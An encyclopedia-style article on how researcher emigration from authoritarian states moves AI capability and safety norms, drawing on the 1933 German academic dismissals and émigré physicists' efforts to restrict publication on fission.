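# Researcher emigration from authoritarian states and the spread of AI capability and safety norms

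## What moves when a researcher emigrates

Researcher emigration is the movement of scientists and engineers from the country where they trained or worked (the country of origin) to another where they continue their research (the host country). Researchers have long left authoritarian states. German universities dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scholars from 1933, physicists left the former Soviet Union in large numbers after 1991, and software workers left Russia and Belarus in the 2020s. The subject attracts attention now because a fairly small group of people know how to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of them work far from where they grew up.

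These cases bear on how a researcher's move changes what each country can build, and on whether researchers keep the safety habits of their old workplace when they start at a new one.

When a developer who trains AI models leaves a company in a state that restricts departure and joins a foreign laboratory, her old employer loses her work and whatever she knew about its models that nobody wrote down. The new laboratory gains a skilled colleague, though she may not be fully productive until she has learned its software and practices. If she used to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, she may continue, or she may stop because nobody around her does it. The state may also make it harder for her former colleagues to follow through coercive retention, which means keeping skilled people by force or threat. Its methods include exit bans (official orders that forbid a person to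 leave the country), held passports, exit fees and pressure on relatives. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's rules of September 2026 allow exit bans for some breaches of technology export law.

There is much more evidence on whether emigrating researchers spread AI capability than on whether they spread safety norms. Papers, patents and job titles leave records that scholars can count decades later, while a habit of holding back risky models usually leaves none.

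### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, and whose rulers face few legal limits on coercion. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes one of the best-known classifications of countries along these lines. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 35 are closed, meaning that they hold no multiparty elections for the executive. The other 57 are electoral, meaning that they hold such elections but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness at the polls to count as democracies. China and Belarus are closed autocracies, while Russia, Hungary, India and Singapore are electoral ones.

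Because of that last grouping, using the index as the sole test would mean counting every Indian engineer who moves to California as an emigrant from an authoritarian state. V-Dem separates autocracies from democracies by their elections and political freedoms. It uses checks by courts and legislatures only higher up the scale, to divide liberal democracies from electoral ones. A country can therefore be classed as an electoral autocracy while its courts still restrain the police to some degree. The definition above is narrower because it requires a state to fail on both counts. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day China, Belarus and Russia all clearly meet it.

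Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a "grey zone" between autocracy and democracy, where measurement error could change their classification. Eight are just on the autocratic side, including Mexico and Indonesia, and thirteen are just on the democratic side, including Malaysia and Kenya. The world has between 84 and 105 autocracies, depending on how these countries are classified. Researchers who leave one authoritarian state do not always move to a democracy, since some host countries, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are also autocracies on this index.

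### Capability and tacit knowledge

AI capability means what a country's laboratories can build, given their researchers, computing power, data and money. Some of these inputs cross borders more easily than others. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) listed what China might want to steal from American AI companies: the weights of the models (the numbers learned in training), the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training them, and the chips they run on. Thieves can copy weights and smuggle chips, but tacit knowledge is harder to take without the people who have it.

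Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that written papers and code do not fully convey, so novices have to learn it by working alongside more experienced people. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) contrasts it with codified knowledge, which fits into instructions, and adds that the two depend on each other, because a reader usually needs some tacit knowledge to interpret instructions and adapt them to real conditions. In AI, an engineer who has watched several large training runs go wrong may recognise early which fault is developing and which setting to change, while a newcomer with the same manual does not. Some of the best-known evidence that such skill is hard to replace comes from weapons programmes.

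When a developer emigrates, her code stays on her employer's servers, but her country of origin loses her ability to use it well and to teach junior colleagues. Part of the damage may therefore show only years later, when those juniors ought to have become seniors. The loss also depends on how many colleagues share her skill. The country loses little if thirty people worked on the same training runs, but a great deal if she alone understood why they kept failing.

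Restrictions on movement most directly affect tacit knowledge. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep the networks and resources to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. This is one analyst's forecast and nobody has measured it yet, but the mechanism is plausible, since papers and published code would keep circulating without the people who know how to get the best out of them.

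### Safety practices, safety norms and four outcomes

A safety practice is something a laboratory does to prevent harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Checking that a chatbot avoids politically forbidden subjects does not count, because its purpose is censorship. A safety norm is a shared expectation among colleagues that a safety practice ought to be followed. A laboratory can have the practice without the norm if it runs tests only because the law requires them and would stop if the law changed. It can also have the norm without a written rule if colleagues would criticize a researcher who skipped the tests.

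The difference matters for emigration because a practice can travel as a document, whereas a norm depends on people who hold it and on colleagues who go along. Four things can happen to it after a move:

- The researcher carries the norm, and keeps to the expectations of the previous workplace even where the new one does not demand it.
- The researcher sheds the norm, perhaps because the new employer rewards speed or because nobody else keeps to it.
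- The researcher adopts a norm from the host, one that the old workplace never had.
- The researcher moves back and brings a norm home from abroad. Someone who trained or worked abroad and then returned to the country of origin is a returnee.

A researcher who emigrates can keep some norms and drop others, such as keeping a habit of careful testing while dropping a habit of secrecy. Observers often can't tell whether a newcomer who tests models brought that norm or is following local rules, because the old and new laboratories may both test. Only a move between laboratories with different testing practices can show which. A researcher can also keep a norm without spreading it. A junior engineer, for example, may still believe that a model needs more testing but have no say over when it ships.

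There is little evidence on any of this, and most of it concerns related matters. On adoption, Shiltsev (2025), in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, writes that Soviet physicists who joined multinational teams at laboratories such as Fermilab and CERN got used to sharing data openly, dividing up responsibility and running projects as their foreign colleagues did. These are working practices, none of them specifically about preventing harm. The physicists also learned some of this in joint experiments before they emigrated, so researchers can pick up foreign habits without moving abroad.

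The closest evidence on norms that researchers bring home comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, traced the careers of its contributors and found that 70.3 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 researchers with any US affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Johnston and Zegart describe them as carrying methods and credentials from the American research system, but citation counts can't show whether they also brought safety norms.

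### How large is the loss?

The number of researchers who emigrate is, by itself, a poor measure of how much output a country loses, because the loss also depends on how productive they are compared with those who stay. In a country with 100 AI researchers, where 90 produce one unit of work a year each and ten produce two each, total output is 110 units. If those ten leave, output falls by 20 units, or 18 percent, although only 10 percent of the researchers have gone. When a share *s* of researchers leaves and each of them produces *k* times as much as each of those who stay, the proportional loss is *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*). With *s* at 0.1, the loss is 10 percent when *k* is 1, 18 percent when *k* is 2 and 36 percent when *k* is 5.

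What happens afterwards can shrink the figure or enlarge it. Each row below changes one thing.

| After the ten have left | Annual output | Loss against 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 90 | 18% |
| Ten recruits, producing one unit each, fill the posts | 100 | 9% |
| Four emigrants return and produce two units each, as before | 98 | 11% |
| Four emigrants return and now produce three units each | 102 | 7% |
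| All ten stay abroad, and each adds half a unit at home through joint work | 95 | 14% |
| The 90 who stayed each produce 5% less for want of advice | 85.5 | 22% |

The effects can also combine. If ten recruits fill the posts and four emigrants return and produce three units each, output reaches 112, slightly more than at the start. This would not be brain drain in the strict sense, which is a net loss of skilled people that lowers what the country of origin can do. But if the recruits need five years of training, the country forgoes 20 units a year while it waits, or 100 in all, which is nearly a year of its original output.

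How many researchers return depends partly on the opportunities at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that five or ten years earlier China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI, but that its companies and universities have since caught up rapidly and now attract researchers abroad more strongly. Continued collaboration between emigrants and colleagues at home is well documented in physics. Shiltsev describes Russian émigrés who co-supervised students, arranged access to equipment and set up joint projects for colleagues in Russia. The half unit in the table is an invented number, but this kind of collaboration does occur. It requires emigrants who want to stay in touch and a state that lets them.

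The host country may gain more or less than the origin country loses. A researcher who produced two units of work at home might produce three abroad with better computers, or one if forced to take a job outside research. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all eleven researchers whom Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants educated in other countries, seven of them born in China. This shows that the lab drew heavily on foreign talent, but how much Meta gained also depends on whom it would have hired instead.

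The same reasoning applies to the country of origin, because some emigrants would have stopped doing research even if they had stayed. Shiltsev estimates that roughly half of all researchers in post-Soviet Russia left the profession during the 1990s and 2000s, while about 5 percent emigrated permanently, so emigration accounts for only part of the decline. The arithmetic also has a weakness, because it treats research output as the sum of individual contributions. Training a very large model may depend on a few people without whom the project would fail, and in that case an average loss of 18 percent would be a poor measure of the effect of their leaving.

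### Selection, and what a good test would compare

Researchers who emigrate differ from those who stay even before they move. This difference is due to selection, and it can easily be mistaken for an effect of the move. In the example above, nobody's output changed, but an observer who saw only the period after the move would find emigrants producing two units each abroad and stayers producing one each at home, and might conclude that emigration doubles a researcher's output.

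Selective emigration can also create a difference in caution between those who leave and those who stay. Imagine 100 developers, of whom 40 would delay a model that failed a safety test and 60 would release it anyway. If 20 of the cautious developers and 10 of the others emigrate, 67 percent of the emigrants are cautious, compared with 29 percent of the 70 who stay. A survey would find a gap of 38 percentage points, which a reader might attribute to the host country's safety culture even though none of the developers changed their views. Selection could equally make emigrants less cautious, if ambitious people leave to escape rules they find tiresome. Employers also select when they hire applicants who already share their views. Return migration is selective too, because those who go home are seldom a random sample of those who went abroad.

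A good test would observe the same people before and after the move, and compare them with similar people who wanted to leave and could not. If the share of emigrants who insist on safety tests rose from 67 to 80 percent, while the share in the comparison group rose from 65 to 75 percent because the whole field had become more careful, the move would account for about 3 of the 13 points. A better way to test whether emigrants carry norms with them is to compare newcomers in similar jobs at the same host laboratory, some from strict workplaces and others from lax ones. To test whether norms spread, one would compare teams that received such newcomers with similar teams that did not.

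A natural experiment is an outside event that moves some people and not others, so that researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the two groups. A visa lottery is the cleanest kind. A decree that dismisses scholars because of their ancestry can also serve, since it doesn't select them by how cautious they are. Exit restrictions may be useful too. Ukraine's martial law limits the departure of many men but not of women, which in principle allows a comparison between them. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a study of internationally mobile Ukrainian scholars, analysed neither gender nor the effect of martial law on men, and even with those data, researchers would have to account for other differences between men's and women's careers. A purge also frightens the people it spares, and if their work suffers, they no longer show what would have happened without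 it.

### Counting moves

All of this depends on knowing which researchers moved. According to *An Evaluation of Researchers' Migration Patterns in Europe using Digital Trace Data* (2023), there are no official data on researcher migration, so scholars rely on records created for other purposes.

The most common evidence of a researcher's move is the affiliation on published papers. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) infers a migration when an institution in a new country appears as an author's sole or first-listed affiliation on two papers in a row, and covers only authors with 10 to 200 publications. These rules filter out short visits and clerical errors, but they also leave out young engineers with only a handful of papers and can misplace someone who works abroad but still lists the home university first. Scopus, a large commercial index of publications, sometimes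 merges authors with similar names, so the European study instead used ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a unique identifier. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tested several affiliation-based measures against the ORCID job histories of 63,697 graduates to see how many of the inferred moves were real and how many real moves the measures had missed.

Second affiliations make emigration especially hard to measure. The Ukrainian study found that the number of scholars at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences who moved abroad grew only modestly after the invasion, while the number who held a foreign affiliation alongside their Ukrainian one rose more substantially. Whether the academy appears to have been losing its people or finding them a second source of support depends largely on which group is counted. In AI, developers who join companies that publish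 little also disappear from the publication record.

Other analysts use the country of a person's first degree to indicate origin. This works for people who never publish, but it misclassifies anyone who went abroad for that degree and doesn't show when people moved or whether they returned. Using birthplace instead can produce yet another result for the same group. Following a fixed list of researchers over several years, as the Carnegie Endowment did, captures returns but misses everyone who entered the field after the list was drawn up.

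Online profiles show moves sooner and cover much of industry, but they are self-reported. Some researchers forget to update them, and others have good reason to hide where they live. None of these methods identifies researchers who tried to leave and failed, because their papers, degrees and profiles look the same as those of colleagues who never wanted to go.

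## 1933 to 1945: scholars dismissed from German universities

The German dismissals of 1933 are unusually well documented, even for scholars who never left Germany. In 1936 the Emergency Alliance of German Scholars Abroad, an aid organisation founded by dismissed scholars, published a list of about 1,650 researchers who had lost their posts, so that foreign universities could hire them. Economists have since combined that list with university calendars, patents and citation counts to estimate what Germany lost and what the United States gained. They estimated effects on capability but did not record whether the émigrés worked more or less cautiously than their new colleagues.

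### The law of April 1933

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after taking power, the Nazis enacted the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) quotes the two main provisions. Paragraph 3 forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. An implementing decree applied this to anyone with even one Jewish grandparent, so baptised Christians of Jewish descent also lost their posts. Paragraph 4 let the government dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty, and all members of the Communist Party had to be dismissed.

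Jewish civil servants could at first stay if they had held office since 1 August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Officials applied these exemptions so strictly that a doctor who had served in a field hospital did not count as a front-line soldier. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 ended the exemptions, but some exempt scholars had already left. The physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, could have kept his post but resigned in protest ten days after the 1933 law passed. The dismissals spread to Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938.

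Waldinger cites a 1937 count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15 percent of the 7,266 researchers at German universities. In mathematics he found 41 dismissals among 224 professors, or 18.3 percent, using "professor" for anyone with the right to lecture. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, counted 93 dismissals among 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, or 17.4 percent, though their figure includes Austria and runs to 1941. Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of Waldinger's work on physicists, chemists and mathematicians, puts the share dismissed in 1933 and 1934 at 13 to 18 percent.

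### Who escaped, and where they went

Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, reconstructed the careers of 1,370 dismissed academics who had at least one Jewish grandparent, and located 1,327 of them at several dates. By January 1939, 74 percent had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81 percent. The Nazis murdered 6 percent, directly or indirectly. Of the German Jewish population as a whole, 31 percent had emigrated by 1939 and 51 percent by 1945.

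In January 1945, 473 of these academics were in the United States and 246 in the United Kingdom, followed by 67 in Palestine, 46 in Switzerland and 36 in Turkey. Many of those in the United States had first spent time in Britain. Between 1934 and 1945, Cambridge took in 57 of the dismissed academics, more than any other university. Istanbul came second with 51, ahead of Oxford.

Germany did little to keep the dismissed scholars. The government placed no formal restrictions on emigration during the 1930s, although it used the Reich Flight Tax to confiscate the assets of Jews who left or seemed about to. The tax was an exit fee, but it was meant to rob emigrants rather than keep them in Germany. By October 1941 the government had forbidden Jews to emigrate, and it then began systematic deportations to the death camps.

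Finding a country and an employer was harder, and help from former colleagues mattered a great deal. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He found the younger mathematician Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, then helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York.

To find out how typical this was, Becker and colleagues counted each academic's Jewish colleagues who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and had emigrated by the start of 1935. Academics with many such colleagues may have differed from the rest, for example because they had worked in several departments. The study therefore used the exemptions in the law, because whether a colleague lost his post in 1933 or only after 1935 depended largely on what he had done in the First World War,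 which had nothing to do with the academic being studied. Ten more ties to early émigrés raised the probability of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points.

The effect was much larger in the humanities and social sciences (about 15 points) than in the natural sciences and medicine (3.5 points). Becker and colleagues suggest that foreign universities could judge a German chemist by published papers, since scientists in most countries read the German journals, but needed somebody to vouch for a historian. Ties also mattered less soon after colleagues stopped working together. Ten more ties to people who still worked with the academic in 1933 raised the probability by almost 10 points, while ten more ties to former colleagues raised it by 5.

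If two dismissed academics in the same subject had been colleagues in Germany, they had a 5 percent chance of working in the same foreign city at some point before 1945, compared with 0.3 percent if they had not. This could matter for norms, because people probably keep a habit more easily among others who share it, but Becker and colleagues did not study work habits.

Reputation also helped academics emigrate. Those in the top tenth of their subject by reputation were 11.5 percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939 than those in the bottom half. The government had dismissed people without regard to their research, but those who reached safety were not a random sample of the people dismissed.

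### What Germany lost

Losses varied widely between departments. Fifteen of the 33 mathematics departments in Waldinger's study lost nobody in 1933 and 1934, while Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of its 13. David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister in 1934 that there was really no mathematics in Göttingen any more, after the minister asked how it was doing without Jewish influence.

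The dismissed mathematicians were younger than those who stayed, averaging 43 years old against 50, and far more productive. Waldinger weighted the articles each professor had published between 1925 and 1932 by how often later authors cited them. On this measure the dismissed averaged 3.71 a year and those who stayed 0.93, a ratio of about four to one. The dismissed made up 18.3 percent of Germany's mathematics professors but had produced 46.8 percent of the citation-weighted total. The formula *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*), with *s* at 0.183 and *k* at 4, gives nearly the same loss, 47 percent.

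Waldinger then studied how the loss of professors affected doctoral students. Using data on the 690 students who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, he compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that did not. Comparing changes accounts for the fact that some departments, such as Göttingen, were better to begin with. The method does require that the two groups of departments were on similar trends before 1933, and he reports several checks showing that they were.

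In ten of the 18 departments that dismissed anyone, the average quality of the staff rose because the dismissed professors had fewer citations than those who remained. This helped Waldinger separate the effect of having fewer professors from the effect of having worse ones.

He found that when the average quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation lower, a student was about 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. These are large effects, since only 24 percent of all students published in a top journal and 19 percent became full professors. The same difference in quality reduced a student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of 11.

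Students could rarely continue with their old supervisors, because most dismissed professors left the country immediately and the few who remained could no longer use university resources. Universities were slow to replace the professors. The states had put the dismissed chairholders into early retirement and did not want to pay both a pension and a salary for the same chair, so a university could appoint a successor only if the dismissed professor gave up the pension.

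Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) found no evidence that the scientists who stayed became less productive when their own department lost colleagues, even very good ones. The study used data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

In an earlier draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, he attributes this to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. They depended on colleagues in their own department, while an established chemist could write to specialists elsewhere. Established scientists did become less productive when they lost a co-author. He estimates in the 2009 draft that losing one of average quality cut a scientist's productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The abstract of the published article omits these figures, which is a reason to rely on them less.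 They are plausible, though, since Onozuka notes that the dismissed scientists and those who stayed almost stopped working together.

The departments still declined, even though most of the remaining professors kept up their output. The departments had lost the work the dismissed scholars would have produced, and they appointed weaker scholars afterwards. Moser and colleagues, summarising Waldinger's research, describe the fall in output as large and persistent, and trace it to these appointments.

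Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists through the dismissals with the damage from bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their skills, reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run. The results for students suggest that this is partly because weaker professors train weaker students, some of whom later become professors, while a university can rebuild a lecture hall in a few years.

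### What the United States gained

Moser and colleagues studied the effects of the move on the country that received the scholars. They chose chemistry because patents record chemists' inventions well, whereas the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb produced knowledge that often stayed secret and seldom led to patents.

The researchers searched for every US patent granted between 1920 and 1970 to any of the 535 German and Austrian chemists. They found 946 patents in 166 technology classes, the categories the US Patent Office uses to sort inventions. Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 had gone on to work in the United States. These 26 had patents in 60 of the classes. The other 106 classes, which contained patents only by the other chemists, served as the comparison. The researchers then counted the patents that US inventors received in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

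| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before the dismissals | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 comparison classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Patenting in the émigrés' fields therefore grew by about 108 more patents per class per year than in the others. After Moser and colleagues adjusted for the age of each field, patenting by foreigners and agreements among firms to pool their patents, the difference fell to 75.4, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes (240.9). Their 2014 article gives the same percentage. Fields with more émigré patents saw larger increases. The increase was too small to distinguish from zero in fields with only one émigré patent, but reached almost 130 patents a year in fields with three or more.

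The émigrés may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had held US patents before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. Because the chemists did not foresee their dismissal, they are very unlikely to have chosen their fields for expected growth in the United States.

The corrected estimate uses the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. These were 33.9 percentage points more likely than other classes to become émigré classes, and patenting by US inventors in them rose by 57.8 patents a year relative to the rest. If the émigrés caused all of that rise, their effect on a class they entered was about 170 patents a year (57.8 divided by 0.339). This is 71 percent of the comparison average and more than twice the uncorrected estimate.

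The estimate is larger after correction, which suggests that the émigrés worked in slower-moving fields, and historical evidence supports this. Antisemitism kept them out of some of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish, and American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists. Errors in measuring which fields the émigrés worked in could also have made the uncorrected estimate too low.

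Neither figure is exact. When Moser and colleagues allowed each field to follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates lost statistical significance, and the estimates for the dismissed chemists' old fields shrank. The increase also seems too large for so few professors to have caused alone. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, though some may count in more than one class, and only 13 of the 26 émigrés held any US patents. Moser and colleagues point out that they observed a small and prominent part of a larger migration, and that younger German chemists who were not yet professors patented in the same fields. The estimates probably capture the effect of that larger group.

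The study also followed individual inventors to see where the extra patents came from. Americans who already worked in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. (US mathematicians even published less in fields that Soviet émigrés entered after 1991.) The increase came from inventors new to those fields. Most of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so the increase was not simply due to inventors moving from neighbouring branches of chemistry.

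People who shared patents with an émigré professor mostly became active in that professor's field after 1940 and kept patenting in it through the 1950s. The co-inventors of these collaborators also patented more in the émigrés' fields. The overall effect peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge passes slowly from person to person. An assessment of the émigrés' value in 1938 would have missed most of it. Germany's losses similarly came more through students and later appointments than through the established professors who had worked alongside those dismissed.

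### How far the results carry over

The dismissals make a good natural experiment because the government chose whom to remove by ancestry and politics. The selection was not random, as the fourfold gap in mathematics shows, but a department's losses did not depend on its prospects after 1933. In ordinary emigration, researchers often leave a laboratory because it is running out of money or ideas. If its output then falls, it is hard to tell whether their departure caused the decline or resulted from it.

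The American evidence is more open to selection bias than the German, because it depends on who reached the United States and found work there. Correcting for choice of field does not remove the selection by US consuls and employers. British universities had often hired the most prominent scholars first. A country that recruited more freely might gain more from the same number of people.

These studies also compare departments or fields within one country, so their results leave out anything that affected every German department alike, such as the Nazi limits on student numbers. The results therefore do not measure the total loss to German science.

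The circumstances of 1933 were also extreme. The professors left almost all at once, their posts stayed empty for years, and they stopped writing papers with colleagues at home. Researchers who emigrate by choice often keep collaborating with colleagues at home, and some return. A country that gradually loses the same share of its researchers would probably suffer less, unless the students leave too.

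The comparison between people and buildings is the hardest to apply to AI. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and persistent fall in output. A mathematician in the 1930s needed little equipment, but training large AI models takes enormous computing power, so losing its chips could set an AI laboratory back far more than bombing set back a mathematics department.

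## 1939 to 1957: émigré physicists and restraint over the atomic bomb

The physicists who fled fascist Europe and worked on the atomic bomb left better evidence of what they thought governments should do with their work than émigré chemists left in their patents. They argued about the weapon in letters, telegrams and petitions, many of which survive. Refugees urged the American and British governments to develop the bomb. Some of these refugees also tried to keep the underlying science secret, opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and later campaigned against the arms race.

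### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, reached England in 1933 after fleeing the Nazi persecution of Jews. He soon saw that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, and each of those did the same to another atom, the chain reaction would release enormous energy. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the methods he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also found secrecy alien to science.

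In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard, then unemployed, heard the news in New York in January 1939. He tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on a possible chain reaction secret. Fermi, who had just left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

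On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris, that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable arrived, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

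The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently that month, as Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

At the end of March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, sent a telegram to a friend of Weisskopf's on Joliot's team. They suggested that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay publication. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, agreed to support the plan, as did a fission group in Washington. The Danish physicist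 Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy, but he and his colleagues also had practical objections. Under Szilard's plan, a laboratory that withheld its results would lose credit, and perhaps funding, if another published, and the French doubted that everyone would comply. As far as they knew, the plan came from just two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with making the French team's discovery first, so the secret already seemed to be out.

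George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide, then concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group published. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear energy research.

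Szilard tried again in February 1940, after war had broken out in Europe, by asking the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on nuclear reactor design. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for reactors. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists later got carbon's absorption wrong and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure could have changed the course of the war.

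That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, succeeded where Szilard had failed. Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian émigré, had persuaded Breit in long conversations that secrecy was necessary. He used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks he and his colleagues controlled what American journals published on the subject, without help from the government. Ernest Lawrence, an American-born physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Breit had better connections than Szilard, but he also made his proposal as German troops were overrunning France, so it is hard to tell whether his connections or the timing mattered more.

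### Two appeals to build the bomb

Szilard wanted the American government to support the research as well as keep it from Germany. With his help, Albert Einstein, a refugee from Germany, wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. They warned that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and asked for faster research, a secure supply of uranium and regular contact between the government and physicists. Szilard also sent a memorandum noting that physicists could revive the plan to withhold publications. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had convened a board to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

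The Nuclear Museum in the United States considers Einstein's letter to Roosevelt vital because it led him to set up an advisory Uranium Committee. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) argues that the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. By early 1941 the committee had failed to persuade the scientists running American war research that a bomb was worth attempting. Wellerstein has the stronger case, since he follows events up to the decision to build the weapon and finds that the decisive push came from Britain, although that push also began with two refugees.

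In March 1940, Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, were working at the University of Birmingham. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. The true amount is many times larger, but still far less than the tons of ordinary uranium that physicists had previously thought necessary.

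Frisch and Peierls thought that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country." They nevertheless urged Britain to start production as soon as possible. They argued that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. They also asked the government to keep their memorandum secret, in case a rumour set a German scientist thinking along the same lines.

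Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* recounts that the two men gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist and their superior at Birmingham. He passed it to Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government. A British committee on atomic energy that had been about to disband then continued as the MAUD Committee. It concluded that a bomb was much easier to build than the Americans believed, and Oliphant took this conclusion to the United States in 1941. According to Wellerstein, American science administrators then took the work away from the Uranium Committee and turned it into a serious weapons programme, which became the Manhattan Project.

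According to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, other refugee physicists refused to have anything to do with the bomb, including Max Born, whom the Nazis had driven from Göttingen, and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission after escaping from Germany.

### The Chicago appeals of 1945

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. On 1 June, a government committee recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch in Chicago, formed their own committee when this news reached them. James Franck, who had resigned his German professorship in protest in 1933, chaired it.

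In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They accepted that the United States might later use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

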